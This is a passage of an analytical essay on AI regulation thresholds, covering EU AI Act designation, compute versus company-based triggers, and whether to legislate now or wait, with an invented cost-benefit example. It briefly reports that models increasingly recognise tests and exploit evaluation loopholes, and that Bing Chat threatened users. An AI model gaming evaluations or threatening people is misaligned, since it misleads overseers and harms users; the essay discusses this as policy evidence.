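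It is also unclear what a developer has to prove. The law firm Freshfields says the developer must show that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. On that reading, a developer whose model has fallen well behind the most advanced ones has a strong case. Under Article 52, however, the developer must show that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and falling behind is not exceptional because it happens to almost every model. Technology's Legal Edge calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary" and says the Commission keeps broad leeway in deciding which models count as the most advanced.

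This gives developers only partial legal certainty. A developer knows that it must notify, but cannot predict whether its arguments will succeed. It also has a reason to test its model half-heartedly, which the Commission could detect only with independent tests. A model's distance from the frontier would also be hard to judge, because the most capable models may be ones that competitors use only internally.

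### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the Act's definition. This lets it cover models that the threshold wrongly excludes. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the criteria in Annex XIII as including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost, duration and energy use of training, benchmark results, and reach, such as at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

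The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels matter for models below the threshold, whose developers have no duty to notify anyone. An employee might know that a small model had acquired dangerous capabilities from a larger one long before benchmark scores showed it.

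Designation is less predictable for developers than a fixed number, because a company could lawfully release a model without the extra duties and become subject to them later. A developer can contest the decision, but if the challenge fails, it can request a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or any decision on a rebuttal by early December 2026, though some developers may have submitted rebuttals in confidence. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, when it sent developers two sets of formal requests for information. Neither set was about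 how to classify a model. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

Erben and colleagues accept an imperfect threshold partly because the Commission can designate models below it, but there is no public record of the Commission using this power. Their argument will become stronger if the Commission designates a small model based on its own tests, and weaker if a small model causes harm before anyone has examined it.

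### Filters in sequence and routes in parallel

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone. Like Heim and Koessler, they think it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to use. The more burdensome duties would apply only to models that did badly in later tests.

Testing models before applying full duties can save a lot of money. Suppose 20 models exceed the compute threshold, testing costs $1 million per model, and full duties cost $10 million per model. Applying full duties to all 20 would cost $200 million. If 6 had worrying results, testing all 20 and applying full duties only to those 6 would cost $80 million.

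The drawback is that each filter misses some dangerous models. If, for illustration, the compute threshold catches 90 per cent of them and the tests catch 90 per cent of those, the sequence catches only 81 per cent. If officials could find and designate half of the models that the sequence missed, the share caught would rise to about 90 per cent, but they would also designate some harmless models. A rule that requires a model to meet every condition produces fewer false positives and more false negatives than a rule that requires only one of the same conditions. California, New York and Illinois require both compute and revenue for their heavier duties, whereas the EU accepts either compute or designation.

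Sequential filters also match the order in which information becomes available. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification when a developer commits its computing resources (typically three to four weeks before training), a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. The regulator could use the first notice to book evaluators and the later ones to decide what to test.

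The later stages could use the four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits described in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper recommends Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI generally. Its near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art is Level 2, which gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so even a well-designed sequence would currently still require some trust in the developer.

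How far a filter can be trusted depends on who applies it. Bommasani and colleagues cite as a warning an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and most did nothing visible to comply. They note that outsiders can rerun an evaluation, while checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. The compute filter is therefore harder to verify, though it is also harder to game. Developers have more room to influence the result at the testing stage, so a regulator would want independent evaluators there.

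### Triggers on the company

The remaining option is to base the trigger on the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose covering companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. They don't object to proxies in general, which the law often uses, but they think compute is becoming a worse one.

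The main example given for company-based rules is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 1047. Under a company-based rule, a regulator would not need to know the model's training compute, because OpenAI's spending would bring all the company's work into scope.

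A company-based rule also avoids disputes about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and what it should do if a model keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, then training a new model with that architecture below the threshold. States with a compute rule would have to decide whether the new model is covered because the old one was. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

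They expect compute thresholds to give companies a reason to keep models just below the line. Regulators would respond by auditing training practices, at considerable cost and with little gain in safety. Keeping total research spending below a threshold would be harder, because a company would have to shrink its whole business. It could still move costs to a partner or classify AI research as something else, so the rule would need to cover affiliates and define which spending counts.

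A spending threshold would also help with legal certainty and verification. Companies already keep audited accounts, and a company's yearly spending changes less abruptly than the size of its training runs. Private companies seldom publish what they spend on AI research, but a regulator could require the figure without asking for technical secrets. The small number of companies covered would also suit an agency with few experts. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier firms in the United States.

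They add that some risks, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an insider, belong to the company rather than to any one model. They also want regulators to gather evidence before dangerous abilities are obvious. A company remains covered between one model and the next.

A company's size does not show how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic company-level thresholds because small firms can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and a large firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Measuring AI spending instead of total revenue or staff would avoid covering the large firm but could still miss the small one. A fixed monetary threshold would also go out of date as costs change, though regulators can adjust it for inflation more easily than they can adjust a compute threshold for better algorithms.

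Four hypothetical cases show where the designs differ. In all of them, the largest run uses 10^27 operations, the relative threshold is therefore 10^26, and the company threshold is $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

| Case | EU rule | Relative threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 3 × 10^25, from a developer spending $5 billion | Covered unless rebutted | Not covered | Covered |
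| Small distilled model, 5 × 10^24, from the same developer | Only if designated | Not covered | Covered |
| Small distilled model, 5 × 10^24, from a start-up spending $20 million | Only if designated | Not covered | Not covered |
| New model, 2 × 10^26, from a laboratory spending $600 million | Covered unless rebutted | Covered | Not covered |

A law that applied when either the company's spending or the model's compute passed its threshold would cover every case except the start-up's distilled model. Lowering both thresholds far enough to include that model would also bring in thousands of harmless ones. Officials could cover it without the others only if they had the power to designate individual models and knew that it existed.

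## Whether to adopt an imperfect threshold now or wait for a better one

None of these designs would catch every dangerous model and exempt every harmless one, so legislators must either attach duties to a flawed measure now or wait for a better one. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that today's thresholds are flawed, but they disagree about whether the thresholds will improve with time and how much harm a bad rule does compared with no rule.

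### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this choice the *evidence dilemma*. It is the first in a series of scientific reviews of AI risk, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and started by governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023. In a passage quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, the report warns that precautions based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI abilities made a sudden leap.

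In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the first half of the warning. They write that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. An ineffective rule is a much bigger mistake if it stays in force for ten years than if a legislature repeals it after one. They make no policy recommendations, so they don't say whether acting too early is a greater danger than waiting.

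The dilemma arises because developers improve models faster than researchers can study their effects. For example, by the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial, developers had released stronger models than those most participants had used.

### The case for acting early

Evidence about a rare disaster usually comes too late to prevent it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Its good record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and a regulator who looked only at past harm could not then tell that risk from no risk.

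*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the possibility that AI may soon speed up its own development, compares waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has come under the kitchen door. The comparison supports acting early, but it is a weaker guide to how much to spend. Insurers can set premiums because they know roughly how many houses burn down each year, but nobody knows how often AI models will cause disasters. Homeowners also pay for their own protection, whereas a threshold imposes costs on the developers of harmless models to protect everyone.

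Casper and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that the missing evidence won't necessarily appear if governments wait for it. Companies hold much of the information about their models and have reasons not to publish it or even write it down. Lawyers commonly advise firms that an engineer's written warning can help the other side in a lawsuit. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

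Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process regulation* limits how developers go about their work, much as a food company must print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because such rules are a way to improve that understanding.

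"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process duties that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which AI risks are real. These include registering large models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, the paper found that the United States had put only one of these in place nationally, a government institute for AI safety.

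Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds on the same grounds. If crossing a threshold only requires a company to register its model, a false positive at worst causes unnecessary paperwork. They agree with critics such as Hooker that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, and would want careful cost-benefit analysis before a law used compute thresholds to stop a release.

Early duties would also give officials practice. The first *International AI Safety Report* notes that if the risk of losing control of AI systems is substantial, governments will need to build their capacity to evaluate models well in advance. An agency that has read ordinary reports for two years is more likely to notice an alarming one than an agency created after an accident.

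The evidence may get worse during the wait. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Anyone waiting for better capability tests is assuming that evaluators will improve faster than models learn to recognise tests.

People who profit from delay can misuse demands for proof. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Studies in the 1950s had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, but the first American regulation, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. A 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Energy companies behaved similarly. Researchers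 at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative.

These cases show that an industry can exploit doubt, but the historians who collect them already know that the warnings were right. A fair test would also count the early warnings that turned out to be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies need not share the tobacco industry's motives, and many of these companies have called for transparency themselves.

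In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 others asked for strong evidence before highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues write that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

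### The case for waiting

Governor Newsom gave the best-known official argument against acting on an imperfect threshold when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to the bill's approach.

Newsom argued first that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. False precision carries this risk because a figure such as 10^26 looks like a measured boundary, and legislators who have adopted it may feel less need to pay for tests of the models below it. He offered no evidence that people would react this way. Those smaller models would not have received special scrutiny without the bill either.

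Newsom's second reason was that the bill would burden harmless uses. It would have applied strict standards to a large model even for the most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so much of the harm from a mistake would fall on the state.

The third was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. If a model gives a criminal no more help than a search engine does,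 restricting the model imposes a burden without preventing a crime.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, a legislator cannot justify a costly threshold by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss, because the probability is a guess.

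Supporters of the bill thought Newsom had described it unfairly. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi replied that the bill would mainly have required companies that spend $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol of their choice, and that Newsom had said the state must adopt safety protocols. thezvi's description fits much of the bill, but it omits the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, which a company could not have complied with through paperwork alone.

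Even a sensible threshold becomes outdated. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes this objection to the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, half the speed that Ho and colleagues estimated. Even at that rate, a capability that initially took 10^26 operations would take less than 10^25 after about four and a half years, so the legislature would have to update the law repeatedly.

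A failed threshold could also reduce trust in the regulator. If a threshold flags nine models and eight are harmless, the developer of the ninth may assume its warning is also a false alarm. Developers who have spent money complying with a figure that its own proposers call outdated may resist the next one, even if it rests on better evidence. No study has measured this effect among AI developers.

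The last argument for waiting is that rules are hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose early designers wrote its protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a student, got into 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Engineers knew about the weaknesses, but by then the design had spread too widely to replace. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that safety should be built in early, but the example is just as good a reason to be careful about any early choice, including a threshold that other legislatures will copy.

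### What a year of waiting bought

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. During that year, Bommasani and colleagues wrote the report he had requested and received more than 60 submissions on a draft. The delay produced a lighter law that more people could support.

The year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 didn't produce a better compute threshold. SB 53 kept the old number, still without the analysis that Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for lacking. Evidence about risk did grow during that year. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, as well as Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This evidence strengthened the case for having some rule but didn't show how much training compute should trigger it.

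Waiting improves a threshold only if somebody uses the time to study where it should be. In California, nobody had that job.

### Duties that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position and neither support nor oppose any particular bill. They argue that simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier industries can justify a policy even before harm is observed, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. But because the evidence about some AI risks is still inconclusive, they would begin with policies that produce more of it, such as public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

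Their proposal for incident reports shows how such a duty can start small. The government would first define a narrow set of harms, so that the reports were consistent and officials could read them all. Officials would then use the reports to decide which harms to add. Developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily. Reporting would cost a company money only when something had gone wrong, whereas an audit is an annual expense.

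Casper and colleagues start from the opposite position but reach nearly the same first step, as do several critics of regulation. Reason Foundation prefers SB 53 to SB 1047 because disclosure leaves room for experiments and gives legislators the information to refine the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The remaining dispute is about the next step. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, while Casper and colleagues worry that a high standard of proof will let companies postpone substantive rules indefinitely.

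*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties, monitor the results and revise their controls. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts "predict-then-act" policy, in which planners rank threats and prepare for the most likely ones, with the "monitor-and-adapt" approach used in Dutch flood protection. It classes companies' if-then commitments as partly "monitor-and-adapt", because a company can decide how to respond to a dangerous ability without predicting when it will appear.

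A fixed compute threshold belongs mostly to the first group, because its drafters had to predict how large a dangerous model would be. It could move towards the second if officials compared it with new evidence and could change it. California's officials can compare it with new evidence but must ask the legislature to change it.

### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the cost of the duties and the chance of revision matter so much. The unit is what one harmless developer pays to comply with a demanding rule.

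The net value of acting now is

V = (R × s × L) − (H × c) − (q × K)

R is the number of risky models the threshold catches, s is the share of their harm that the duties avert, and L is the loss each would otherwise cause. H is the number of harmless models the threshold flags, and c is the cost to each. The last term is the chance q that the rule stays in force after it has stopped working, multiplied by K, the cost if that happens.

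Suppose the threshold catches one risky model that would cause a loss of 100, and the duties avert a fifth of it. The threshold also flags eight harmless models at a cost of 1 each, and the chance of persistence is one half:

V = (1 × 0.2 × 100) − (8 × 1) − (0.5 × K) = 12 − 0.5K

Adopting the threshold now is better than waiting only if K, the damage a failed rule would do, is below 24. A legislator who thinks K is higher should wait, even though the rule would do some good at first.

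Now suppose that a failed rule catches no risky models and flags 20 harmless ones a year until somebody corrects it. Under a demanding rule, two years of delay would cost 40, well above the limit of 24. Compare this with a light disclosure duty that costs each developer only a tenth as much but averts only 5 per cent of the loss:

| Duty | Time to correct a failed rule | Harm averted | Cost to harmless developers | Expected cost of persistence | Net value |
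|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 2 years | 20 | 8 | 20 | −8 |
| Demanding | 6 months | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Light | 2 years | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Light | 6 months | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

The light duty is worth adopting whether correction is slow or quick, but the demanding duty is worth adopting only if correction is quick, in which case it is the better of the two. People who want strong safeguards therefore have as much reason as their opponents to insist on a working procedure for revision.

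The light rule also takes less evidence to justify. The calculation assumes that the threshold certainly catches a risky model. If this is uncertain, the demanding rule's expected benefit exceeds its immediate cost only when the probability of catching one is above 8/20, or 40 per cent. For the light rule, the probability must be above 0.8/5, or 16 per cent. Including persistence would raise both figures.

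The false security that Newsom worried about can make even light duties a bad policy. Suppose that a failed threshold also leads officials to neglect small models, causing a loss of 5 units. The light rule with slow correction loses half of that, 2.5 units, so its net value falls from 2.2 to −0.3.

The formula also leaves out the benefit that Casper and colleagues care about most, which is that reports can help legislators write better rules. If a year of reports helped them write a demanding rule that flagged four harmless models instead of eight, the reports would save 4 units, more than the light duty's entire net value in either row. But this depends on the reports containing something new and on somebody using them.

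### What disclosure duties have produced

Experience so far supports the claim that disclosure places little burden on companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. But requiring a company to publish what it already publishes adds little information, so the law's main contribution is to prevent the company from stopping.

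Reason Foundation fears that the reports will become a formality because large developers must summarise their internal risk assessments for the state every three months, even when nothing has changed. However, a developer may specify another reasonable schedule in writing, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A longer interval would reduce the paperwork, but the value of the reports would still depend on whether officials analyse them.

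The claim that disclosure leads to better thresholds has much less support. The US Commerce Department collected information from developers during 2024 and then proposed the same 10^26 figure for its permanent rule. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet use them to check whether dangerous incidents involve models above the threshold.

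The most serious known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, also bypassed the system. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to expand the safeguards in SB 53. OpenAI's own incidents prompted the request, not a pattern in the reports that the law requires.

Other reporting systems have had similar problems. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines, and an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing incident reports. They think the benefits probably exceed that cost. Still, mandatory reporting burdens companies without any benefit if the legislature doesn't pay anyone to read the reports.

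The notification rule for computer exports worked better. Its threshold was crude, but it imposed only a light duty and required officials to review each case by a deadline. SB 53 also imposes a light duty, but it sets no comparable deadline for officials to respond to what they read.

### What costly safeguards have shown

Most experience with costly safeguards comes from companies acting voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they added precautions against biological weapons in 2025. If Anthropic had first waited for a published trial, it would have waited about nine months and still had no clear answer.

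This supports acting early, with some qualifications. The companies chose the safeguards, paid for them and could have withdrawn them, so they could easily have corrected mistakes. Nobody has shown that the safeguards prevented an attack, and this would be hard to show. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had a much higher expected cost.

Legislators have little experience with costly duties tied to an AI threshold. Newsom's veto in California and amendments in New York removed bans on releasing certain models before they took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. These decisions show that costly rules built on incomplete measures tend to lose political support, but not whether the rules would have prevented harm.

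Computer export licensing is the closest precedent to a completed test of an imperfect threshold, and officials took so long to replace its measure that it favours caution about adopting one early. Supporters of early action can reply that the controls concerned weapons programmes, where a single missed sale might have mattered more than the burden of all the licence applications.

### When each side is right

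Adopting an imperfect threshold now makes sense when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the duties are light enough that errors do little damage, and somebody will use the information collected and can move the threshold in either direction. Registration and incident reporting for the largest developers come close to meeting these conditions, except that several of the laws in force make revision difficult. A legislature can fix slow revision by delegating updates or setting a review date, while keeping the duty in place.

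Waiting is better when the duty is expensive and hard to reverse, the legislature could not easily repair a mistake, and a better measure is likely to arrive soon. It is also safer for repairable harms that build up slowly, such as worse customer service, because the evidence will arrive in time to use it. But a decision to wait should come with a deadline, a budget and a named body to do the research. Otherwise nobody can tell it apart from a refusal to regulate, and the year after the veto suggests that the threshold will be no better when the wait ends.

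The decision is hardest when a model might help someone cause mass deaths, disclosure alone would not stop them, and no test can settle whether the model is dangerous. Neither light duties nor more research would protect people in time. An official who restricts the model may impose a heavy burden for no benefit, while one who waits may learn that the model is dangerous only after an attack. A compute threshold is too crude to decide such a case, so the official would have to examine the model itself. A temporary restriction that lapses unless someone presents new evidence, like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, would at least limit how long a mistaken restriction could last.
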